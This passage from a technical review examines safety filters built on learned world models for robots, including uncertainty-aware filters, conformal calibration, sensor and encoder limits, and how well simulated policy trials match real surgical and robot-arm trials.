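- The latent state contains the fact that makes the situation dangerous.
- Somebody has thought of the failure and labelled examples of it. Byrnes's objection to guardrails applies here too, though people may find it easier to label a picture of a spill than to write a rule against spilling.
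- The model correctly predicts the result of the proposed action and of the alternatives.
- A safe alternative exists, and the fallback policy finds it.
- The check finishes in time. Nakamura's filter ran 15 times a second.

Errors in the dynamics network affect the filter twice, because the filter uses the network's predictions both to learn V and to check actions in use. The "max" in the equation also favours actions that the network overrates, as a planner's search does. For example, if the network wrongly predicts that a quick jerk will save a slipping clamp, V will be high for a slipping clamp, and the filter will allow the fast swing that makes the clamp slip.

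Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious or too lax. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's model without any right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable whenever only a right turn could prevent it. In a later experiment by the same laboratory, the training data had no recordings of a car entering one forbidden area. The model predicted that the car would jump from there to a safe place, which made the filter too lax.

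Nakamura and colleagues accept that, even if V were calculated perfectly, the robot would only avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Two later filters are designed to detect when that representation has become unreliable.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as dangerous

The experiment with the jumping car comes from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). Its filter, UNISafe, measures how much an ensemble, or group, of small networks disagree when they predict the next latent state. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random settings, so they tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones.

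Each network also predicts how widely the result may vary. If nurses in the recordings reach with either hand, every network should predict a wide spread, and the spreads should match. This is ordinary randomness, and a filter that treated it as unfamiliar would interrupt normal handovers. UNISafe therefore measures

u = H(all predictions pooled) − average H(each network's prediction)

where H, the entropy, is a measure of spread. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each confidently predicts a different result, the pooled spread is much wider than the individual ones, and u is large. Seo and colleagues use u as their estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

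UNISafe counts a prediction as a failure when the model's uncertainty, u, exceeds a threshold, and includes these failures when training the value function. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid situations where this uncertainty is high, as well as those known to be dangerous.

The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction, a method that calculates it from held-out data. For example, engineers might keep 99 recordings out of training, give each a disagreement score, and sort the scores. To ensure that a new recording from the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, they set it at the 95th smallest score, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. The new score is equally likely to rank in any of 100 places among the held-out scores, and only five of those places are above the threshold.

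This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it doesn't limit how often a dangerous, unfamiliar action gets through, because the networks' predictions may happen to agree. The 5% is also an average over the sets of recordings the engineers might have collected. With any one set of 99, the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%. Seo and colleagues had 100 held-out recordings for their main simulated test and only 30 for their hardware test, where they accepted a 10% rate.

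In the simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. These are the results from 1,000 random starts:

| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

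UNISafe halved the failure rate, but the arm still failed in one in five attempts. Another version of the filter, which did not separate randomness from missing knowledge, lowered the failure rate slightly further, to 18%. But it left 28% of attempts unfinished, and the arm succeeded less often than with no filter.

A plain filter can make a robot more dangerous. A policy trained to copy safe demonstrations failed in 44% of attempts without a filter and 51% with the plain one. Seo and colleagues found that the plain filter overrates unfamiliar actions, so it sometimes replaces a tolerable action with a worse one. UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 15%, but 28% of attempts were unfinished.

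The uncertainty check matters most when there are few recordings of danger. In a simulated driving task, UNISafe and a plain filter without the check were both trained on 1,000 careful drives plus a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in a crash. Without random drives, the plain filter was no better than chance at telling safe states from unsafe ones, while UNISafe had a balanced accuracy of 84% (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states). With 500 random drives, both reached 97%. Medical robots will probably have few recordings of danger to train on.

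For the hardware test, the researchers used a real arm and a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter on. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter, but in only 8% with UNISafe. However, the blocks were in the same arrangement as in training, and replays of failures can't show how often a filter would interrupt a good move. In a separate demonstration, a person operating the arm could still make the careful movements the game requires.

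UNISafe also halts the arm so that a person can step in if the networks disagree too much even about the fallback action. It kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the target block and halted the arm when they changed the scene more drastically.

Seo and colleagues say their statistical guarantee covers only one component of the filter, the detector of unfamiliar predictions. The value function and the fallback policy are approximations with no such guarantee. They add that predictions can also be wrong in familiar conditions, and the detector is not designed to flag those errors.

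### When the networks agree and are wrong

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives an example in which UNISafe's networks agree on a wrong prediction. The networks were trained on 1,500 drives of a simulated car over normal ground. The car was then tested with a slippery patch on which it moved 1.5 times as fast. Because all the networks had learned the normal speed, they predicted positions that the car had already passed, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

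The remedy uses evidence that the robot collects anyway. After each step, the encoder computes a latent state from the new image, and the filter measures how far this is from the latent state the model had predicted. AdaJEPA uses a similar comparison to correct its model. Cao and Bansal leave the model as it is and make the filter more cautious:

1. The filter keeps a list of the recent prediction errors and chooses a radius that covers most of them.
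2. For a proposed action, it predicts the next latent state and searches for the lowest V among all the latent states within that radius.
3. If this lowest value is below the threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

For example, if the handover arm has been travelling 2 centimetres further than predicted, the filter allows a movement only if it would still be safe with a 2-centimetre error in the worst direction.

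Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that new data resemble the old, which is the very assumption that fails on the slippery patch. Cao and Bansal therefore use an adaptive version, which changes the radius as errors arrive. Let αₜ be the share of errors that the radius may leave uncovered at step t, and let α be the long-run target for that share. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 if it wasn't, and λ (lambda) sets the speed of adjustment. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Starting from 0.20, a miss lowers αₜ to 0.16, so the next radius has to cover 84% of the past errors instead of 80%. Each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01, so four such steps undo the change. A fixed maximum keeps the radius from growing so large that it takes in physically meaningless states.

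When the car reached the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. With ACoFi, another adaptive filter, the car crashed. ACoFi tests whether the value function agrees with its own later estimates, and a value function that learned the wrong physics can still pass that test.

Cao and Bansal then simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the model had only its ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the others. They then made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or giving it images up to four steps old. Their filter now had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures, partly because it kept classifying the scene as unfamiliar and stalling. Which filter is better therefore depends on how much harm a stalled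 arm does.

In a hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 60 failed throws and 60 successful ones with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain filter and ACoFi rescued few, while UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the images were ten frames (two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per check, more than twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

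Cao and Bansal also prove a theorem about how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. Over a task of T steps,

share of steps with an error above the radius ≤ α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (T × λ)

Here α_traj is the share of errors in a calibration recording that may exceed the maximum radius. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − α_cal, where α_cal is another rate that the engineers choose. In the tomato experiment, α was 0.2, λ was 0.05, and both α_traj and α_cal were 0.25. For a ten-second task at 15 steps a second, T is 150 and the bound is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.56. The theorem therefore guarantees that in at least 75% of such tasks, the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of the steps.

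The filter may do much better in practice, but the bound is far too loose for a safety claim. Even a tight bound wouldn't limit injuries, because the permitted misses could all come at the moment the arm touches the nurse, and V may be wrong inside the radius as well. The theorem also assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration recordings, but the filter can break this assumption by making recovery movements that the recordings don't contain. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this and say their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

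The paper also notes that the filter is reactive, because the model has to make a visible mistake before the radius can grow. The car had several steps between the start of the patch and the obstacle, but a scalpel that slips without warning may leave no time for the radius to grow. Starting each task with the largest permitted radius gives some protection, but only until enough accurate predictions cause the filter to shrink it.

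### What the sensors leave out

UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter both fail if the latent state lacks the dangerous fact. If neither the predicted latent state nor the one computed from the next image contains the nurse's hidden fingers, the networks agree, the prediction error is small, and the arm moves towards the hand. (A hardware limit on the motors' force would still work.)

The clearest hardware evidence comes from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, but failed in 17 of 20 with the ordinary camera alone.

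An engineer could easily have missed this weakness, because a simple classifier that used only the ordinary camera's latent state was right about the wax 87% of the time. That figure was high mainly because most of the images showed safe wax, and the classifier's balanced accuracy was only 63%. Kim and colleagues recommend estimating how much of the uncertainty about danger a sensor removes. The ordinary camera removed 22% of that uncertainty and the thermal camera removed 80%.

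The paper also describes a model that received only ordinary images but was trained to predict the thermal ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't infer how hot the wax was, so the filter lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

In the second experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can't show whether the bottle is full until rice spills. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

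The team then used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold from 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. This calibration limits missed hazards, whereas UNISafe's limits false alarms. The camera-only filter had to block any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could wait until 24%. These were the results over 50 trials with each kind of bottle:

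| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: rice spilled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: robot allowed to pour | 18% | 60% |

Calibration made the filter with worse information as safe as the better one, but it also made that filter block most of the harmless movements. A hospital that looked only at spills would think the two filters were equally good.

### What the encoder throws away

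An encoder trained to help predict the future may discard a danger that is visible in the image, leaving it out of the latent state. If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent state, any filter that uses only the latent state and the proposed action must give the same answer for both, and it will be wrong about one of them. More calibration data or a better classifier can't correct this error.

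Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a way to measure the problem. They sort recorded actions into groups, called cells, in which both the latent states and the actions are similar. The overlap is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one hazard. For example:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
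| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

A filter that gives one answer per cell can block all ten hazards only by refusing everything in B and C. It then also refuses 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter of this kind can do better on the recorded data. A trained classifier can block the hazards while refusing fewer safe actions, because it can separate actions within a cell. The overlap also depends on how finely the engineers divide the cells, so it is most useful for comparing encoders under the same division.

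Researchers compared three safety filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A block stood in a random place, visible only in the camera images. The first design applied a classifier to the latent state of a finished world model. The second added the safety labels to the world model's training. The third left the world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder that had learned only from the safety labels. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards.

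| | World model's latent state | Labels added to world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The first two filters kept to the 2% limit overall but accepted far more of the hazards that the block caused. They stayed within the limit because many other hazards came from the fixed walls, and the ball's position and speed were enough to detect those. A hospital filter could likewise have a good overall record because it handles common dangers well, yet miss most cases of a rare one. Engineers therefore need to measure the miss rate for each kind of harm.

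Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder distinguished them in 86% of the pairs. This matters for LeCun's proposal to check guardrails on predicted latent states, because the world model was a joint-embedding design that he had helped to develop.

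A separate encoder looks like a sensible precaution, and it leaves the planner unchanged. But the evidence comes from one simulated maze and one world model. In that test, 6% of attempts ended against a wall when the filter used a separate encoder, compared with 1% or less for each of the other two filters, partly because those two stopped the ball so often. A separate encoder also cannot recover what the sensors never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax.

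### Missed hazards and needless stops

Engineers can make any of these filters miss fewer hazards by lowering the level of risk at which it intervenes, but it then refuses more safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measured the trade-off in their maze:

| Accepted share of hazards | Safe actions refused, world model's latent state | Safe actions refused, separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
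| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The better encoder matters a great deal when engineers tolerate few misses, as they would around patients, but makes no difference when they tolerate many.

Needless stops are a bigger problem when hazards are rare. Suppose one handover in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter stops 98% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. In 100,000 handovers, it stops 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and 1,998 safe ones, so only about one stop in 21 is justified. Staff who have learned that nearly every stop is needless may override a justified one too.

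The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks, as risk does with repeated plans. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, running 15 checks a second would needlessly stop about 7% of five-second handovers.

Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished attempt is less serious than a failure, because nothing breaks and the robot can carry on. This holds for a globe or a vase, but Kim's pan of wax overheated if the robot held still. The camera-only filter did intervene in that experiment, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate, so a filter can detect the need to intervene without having learned an effective response.

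The guarantee that Mootz and colleagues prove also depends on a safe way to stop. In their maze, the ball could always brake, and in 2,500 simulated stops it never touched anything after braking. Surgery has no equivalent. A robot that is holding a bleeding vessel closed must not let go, and one that stops with a needle halfway through tissue may tear it when the patient breathes. A failure detector helps then only if a surgeon or another controller can take over at once.

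Drug delivery has the same difficulty on a different timescale. An insulin pump that stops when its predictions become unreliable protects the wearer from an overdose. But a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Interrupting a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure may be dangerous within minutes.

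In these settings, designers have to treat stopping as an action whose consequences the model must predict. The failure classifier needs examples of harm from stopping as well as from continuing. If both would cause harm, V is negative and the filter has no good action left, so it has to intervene earlier. For example, it could prevent the robot from starting a stitch unless the robot can finish it or a surgeon is ready to take over.

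## Whether test results inside a world model hold on real hardware

Engineers want to find a policy's faults before installing the policy on a robot, because a run-time check can miss a danger or catch it when no safe action is left. A world model lets them run thousands of trials without one, but they need real trials to check its results.

### Running the same trial twice

The usual method is paired evaluation, in which the same policy starts from the same situation on the robot and in the model. For the arm that hands instruments to a nurse, it would go like this:

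1. Engineers set up a handover, let the policy control the real arm, and record whether the clamp reaches the nurse's palm.
2. They give the world model the first camera images from that trial, and the policy then acts on predicted images, as it does when engineers train it in a model.
3. A person or a classifier watches the generated video and decides whether the handover succeeded.
4. The engineers repeat this for many starting situations and several policies, then compare the success rates.

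*PiL-World* (2026) uses this design to test whether generated trials follow the real ones, not just whether they look plausible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that the final score contains errors from both the model and the judge in step 3. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its automatic judge against human labels on 48 real robot trials. This is a sensible precaution, but a judge that is accurate on real video may still misjudge generated video.

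Good agreement could support any of three claims, in rising order of strength:

- The model ranks policies correctly, so a team can use it to decide which ones to try on the robot.
- The model predicts a policy's success rate, so the team can use the number itself.
- The model reveals unsafe behaviour that then occurs in reality, so the team can use it to look for hazards.

### What a high correlation can hide

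Most studies report the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. In this invented example, r is 1:

| Policy | Success on the robot | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 64% |
| B | 60% | 74% |
| C | 80% | 94% |

The model ranks the policies in the correct order, but every score is 14 percentage points too high. The error doesn't affect the correlation, which depends on how far each score is from its column's average, because adding 14 to every score raises the average by 14 too. Policy C fails 20% of the time on the robot but 6% of the time in the model, so a hospital that trusted the model would expect fewer than a third of the failures that would actually occur.

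Researchers can measure this error as the bias, which is the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. For ranking errors, many use the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, they take the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there are none. They then average these values over all the policies. If the model had given A 76%, it would have ranked A above B. Their real rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV would be (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07.

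A correlation also depends on which policies the researchers choose. A high value is easier to get when the policies range from hopeless to excellent than when they are all good. Before a release, a manufacturer would probably need to compare several good policies.

### Gemini Robotics policies in a video generator

Google DeepMind fine-tuned its video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the images from four cameras for a given sequence of robot poses. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five table-top tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored the eight-second videos. The team also ran more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests in altered scenes.

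The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were consistently lower. The experiment therefore supports using the simulator to rank policies but not to predict their success rates.

The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would reduce performance the least and unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation was 0.86, but it was based on only a handful of conditions. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies harder to tell apart.

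Choromanski and colleagues also searched for unsafe behaviour by adding hazards to the images. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

This is direct evidence that a world model can reveal unsafe behaviour before anyone is at risk. But the paper gives two examples and no rates, so it's unclear how many simulated hazards would be false alarms or how many real ones the simulator would miss. Both examples were also errors of judgement that a camera can show, which is different from predicting how hard the gripper presses on the hand. The team acknowledges that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper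 was handling another.

### Surgical policies on a practice pad

Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, did a similar test for surgery. They adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos model to a research version of the da Vinci robot and tested three policies, each halfway through training and at the end. The policies had to pick up a needle, pass it between grippers, push it through a practice pad and tie a knot. The team ran ten real trials for each combination of policy, training stage and task, 240 in all, and simulated each starting situation three times.

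Across the 24 combinations, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72, and the simulated rates were on average 14 percentage points too high (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The correlation ranged from 0.84 for tying knots to 0.47 for passing the needle, but each of those figures comes from only six pairs of success rates, so the lower one could easily be due to chance. A typical error was a needle that snapped into a badly aligned gripper. When an automatic classifier judged the videos, the correlation was 0.76 and the bias was 15 points.

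An earlier version of the model, trained without recordings of failures, was almost as accurate at ranking as the full model (average MMRV of 0.146 versus 0.129), but it overestimated success rates by 33 points. A team that looked only at the ranking might have concluded that the recordings of failures hardly mattered.

Zbinden and colleagues also tried a policy on pig tissue, with tasks from gallbladder removal. It succeeded in seven of nine trials on the robot and eight of nine in the world model. This is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a simulator that predicted success every time would have been right in seven of the nine trials. Overall, the study supports a rough ranking of policies on a practice pad, but not the predicted success rates. It didn't test whether the model reveals unsafe behaviour.

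### Realistic video is a poor guide

In *World-In-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-looking predictions lead to better decisions, which matters to teams choosing a simulator. They paired various video models with the same planner, which compared the predicted results of several plans before acting. In a task where the machine moved around to identify a partly hidden object, success depended more on how closely the predictions followed the commands than on how good the images looked.

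When the planner controlled a robot arm and a vision-language model proposed the actions, the best world model raised the success rate only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts. A weaker policy's success rate rose much more, from 24% to 44.7%. All the tasks ran in conventional simulators, so *World-In-World* supports none of the three claims about hardware, but it cautions against using visual quality as a substitute for testing them.

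In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with real robots. Their benchmark contains 2,989 paired recordings from eight tasks, and people graded whether each generated trial ended the same way as the real one. The best evaluators were models that followed the robot's commands faithfully over long rollouts, and these did not always produce the most realistic images. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) recommends reporting measures such as ranking agreement and task success alongside prediction error.

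### Higher correlations in 2026

*ProWorld* (2026) let the policies respond to the generated observations and reported a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real success rates, for three policies on four tasks. The order of the success rates also agreed closely, which supports using the model to rank those policies, though three is a small sample. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy and found a correlation of 0.88. It also compared the kinds of failure, which is more useful for safety because two policies with the same success rate may fail in very different ways. Images may not be enough for good agreement. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), training a vision and touch model to also predict the physical state raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89.

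The bias often makes the policy look better than it is, although Veo's did not. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks easier than they really were. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, say the likely cause is that robot recordings mostly show successes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful demonstrations, carried them out to see which failed, and gave the failed actions to a world model. For a real arm moving a cup, a model trained further on successes alone predicted an outcome closer to success than failure in 27 of 30 cases. Training on confirmed failures as well reduced this to 10 of 30.

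Xu and colleagues warn that a less optimistic model isn't necessarily better. On one set of simulated tasks, their model gave passing scores to only 2.5% of failed attempts, but it also gave failing scores to 99% of successful ones. Both their model and the original, before the extra training, were no better than chance at telling successes from failures.

The size of the bias can also vary with the policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared an existing world model with a conventional simulator and fitted a line to the results:

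predicted success = 0.919 × reference success + 0.087

On this line, a policy that never succeeds scores about 9%, one that succeeds half the time scores 55%, and one that always succeeds scores about 100%. If engineers measured the bias on a good policy and subtracted it from a bad policy's score, they would still overrate the bad policy.

### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

A few real trials can correct the average of many simulated ones. Suppose engineers run 1,000 simulated handovers, and 90% succeed. They also run 50 paired trials, in which the policy succeeds 92% of the time in the simulator and 80% on the robot. In the pairs, the simulator was 12 points too optimistic, so they subtract 12 points from the large simulated result:

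corrected rate = 90% + (80% − 92%) = 78%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The correction removes the bias on average, as long as the paired trials are randomly sampled from the same conditions as the simulated ones. But the correction is itself an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on how often the simulator and the robot disagree in individual trials.

In the example, the robot failed in ten of the 50 pairs and the simulator predicted four failures. If those four were all among the robot's ten, the two disagreed in six trials. If the simulator predicted failure only in trials where the robot succeeded, they disagreed in 14. The averages are identical, but the approximate 95% confidence intervals differ:

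| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 80% | 69% to 91% |
| Corrected, with 6 disagreements | 78% | 69% to 87% |
| Corrected, with 14 disagreements | 78% | 64% to 92% |

The simulator narrows the interval a little with six disagreements, but with 14 the engineers would have done better to ignore it. More simulation would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Even a million simulated trials would only reduce the margin of error in the six-disagreement case from 9.2 points to 9.0.

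Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed this method for robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and called it SureSim. Their confidence intervals are valid for small samples, whereas those in the table are approximations. They tested a policy on 60 objects both on a real arm and in simulation, then on up to 700 more in simulation alone. The width of the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.187 to 0.16. They calculated that this saved over 25% of the hardware trials.

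The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 in that test. With another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation reduced the number of hardware trials needed by about 20%. In a third test, the correlation was close to zero and simulation saved no trials. Badithela and colleagues used a conventional physics simulator and name learned video models as a next step, so a world model may not produce the same savings. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a related statistical method to combine paired real and simulated tests of self-driving cars and four-legged robots.

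The correction applies only to the policy and conditions that the engineers tested. If all 50 pairs involved right-handed nurses, the 12-point correction may be wrong for left-handed ones. A new policy also needs new pairs. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model.

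### Failures that paired trials miss

A world model trained only on recordings of dry clamps may predict a firm grip even when a clamp is wet with blood and would slip in the real gripper. Running more simulated handovers would not expose the error. Paired trials would expose it only if some used wet clamps, and engineers who knew to include those would already suspect the problem. *SC3-Eval* (2026) stops a simulated trial when the model's uncertainty is too high, which happened in about 5% of trials. These stops can show engineers which situations need a real test, but the model can also be wrong about a wet clamp when its uncertainty is low.

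Rare failures are hard to check even when the model has learned the relevant physics. If the arm cuts a glove once in 1,000 handovers, 50 paired trials have only about a 5% chance of including at least one cut. Without a real cut to compare against, the engineers can't tell whether the simulator would have predicted one, so a million simulated handovers without a cut would not establish that the real rate is low.

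## What has been shown with surgical, ultrasound and catheter robots

Medical robots that use world models have worked mainly in simulators, on recordings and on practice models. For *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026 and screened 1,455 records from all of medicine. Only 14 studies met their strict definition, which required testing a learned model of how a state changes over time, not just predicting one outcome. The team describes most current work as retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical. More than half of the 14 studies were available as preprints.

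The count of 14 studies is not exhaustive. Fan and colleagues used software to help screen studies and matched the results against their own reference list. They also describe more than 30 other recent studies, including most of the robots in this section.

### Learning surgical movements

Surgeons have recorded a great deal of video, but few of the recordings include the exact movements of a robot. He, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-H-Surgical*, tried to get around this shortage with a world model first called SurgWorld. They worked in three steps:

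1. They trained a video generator on 2,447 clips from eight kinds of operation, each with an expert's description of what the instruments were doing.
2. They trained it further on 5, 10 or 20 recordings of a surgical robot passing a needle from one arm to the other over a rubber pad. The generator then produced up to 560 new videos of the task.
3. A second network estimated the robot's movements in the generated videos, and a policy learned from these together with the real recordings.

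The team tested the policy on 40 recordings held out of training, measuring how far its proposed movements were from those of the person operating the robot. The average error fell when they added generated videos to the training data, and fell further when they added ten times as many. But the robot never carried out the proposed movements in this test, so the result doesn't show that it would drop the needle less often. The paper also reports a success rate of 73.2%, which is the share of generated videos that surgical experts judged to show the complete task (about 41 of 56).

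In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained this video model to produce robot movements as well as images. The model proposes 16 movements at a time, the robot carries out the first four, and the model starts again from a new image. This is closed-loop control, but it ran only in a simulator of the da Vinci Research Kit, the research version of the da Vinci robot. Training used 10,000 simulated demonstrations, whereas real surgical datasets typically contain a few hundred to a few thousand.

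Across four tasks with needles and pegs, the model succeeded in 77.8% of attempts if it had first learned from surgical video and 63.5% if it hadn't. The size of this benefit depended on when training stopped. In one comparison, the video-trained model's success rate fell from 86% after 80,000 training steps to 34% after 120,000. Bao and colleagues think it had started to fit the demonstrations too closely. The other model improved more slowly, from 65.5% after 80,000 steps to 79% after 160,000. The gap was therefore about 20 points at 80,000 steps, the stage the team used for its main results, but 7 points when each model was at its best. Developers can find the best stopping point in a simulator by running hundreds of attempts, but this would be much harder on tissue.

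Fan and colleagues place both systems at L2 on the four-level scale, because neither compares the predicted results of different actions. Surgical WAM discards its predicted images before the robot moves, so nothing checks the prediction against a limit. It therefore offers little of the safety benefit that LeCun claims for planning.

Research on grasping has gone further on hardware. *SurgTransfer* (2026) describes a grasping world model that builds on DreamerV2, an earlier Dreamer model. It guides the gripper using the target object's outline and distance from the camera. Fan and colleagues report that researchers moved policies of this kind from simulation to real robots and tested them on phantoms (artificial body parts) and on tissue outside the body. The robots could grasp some objects that were not in the training data. Fan and colleagues rate this work L4, the highest level. But mistakes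 in grasping are easier to correct than mistakes in many other parts of surgery, because a robot that misses can usually open its gripper and try again.

### Surgeons' ratings of predicted operations

A surgical simulator needs to predict what an instrument does to tissue, and surgeons are well placed to judge its predictions. In *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a single image from an operation and had it generate the next eight seconds. They used 50 clips from keyhole removals of the womb and operations on the pituitary gland through the nose. Four surgeons, two from each specialty, rated the results from 1 (very poor) to 5 (indistinguishable from reality), with the real continuation as a reference.

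These are the average ratings for the keyhole operations:

| Time into the video | Appearance | Use of instruments | Response of tissue | Surgical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.72 | 3.36 | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| 3 seconds | 3.69 | 2.33 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| 8 seconds | 3.56 | 1.78 | 1.64 | 1.61 |

Picture quality hardly changed, but the video became much worse at showing everything a surgical robot would need to know. Checking only whether it still looked real would have revealed almost none of this decline. Giving the generator the stage of the operation made little difference. With this information, the rating for surgical purpose after eight seconds was 1.81, and the rating for tissue response was slightly lower than without it.

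This was a hard test for Veo because nobody had trained it further on surgical video and a single image doesn't show how the instruments are moving. Veo also received no robot commands, so the task is closer to L1 than to L2. Models trained on surgery should do better, and the surgical experts in He's study preferred the specially trained model to the general one. But they too rated only how plausible the videos looked.

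### Detecting failures during a task

A world model can also help a robot detect failures. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on successful demonstrations, so they did not need to collect recordings of surgical errors. A separate policy controls the robot, and the detector checks whether the scene changes as it normally would after the policy's commands.

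Flow matching trains a network to turn random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution into realistic data through a series of small changes. In this detector, the network learns to produce the latent states that normally follow from the last four observations and the next four commands. To check a movement, the software runs the process backwards from the latent state that actually occurred. A normal state leads back to numbers near the centre of the distribution. If the needle has slipped, the numbers should be far from the centre. The squared distance from the centre is the alarm score.

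The researchers used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from the highest score in each of a set of successful runs. As with UNISafe, this limits false alarms but not missed failures.

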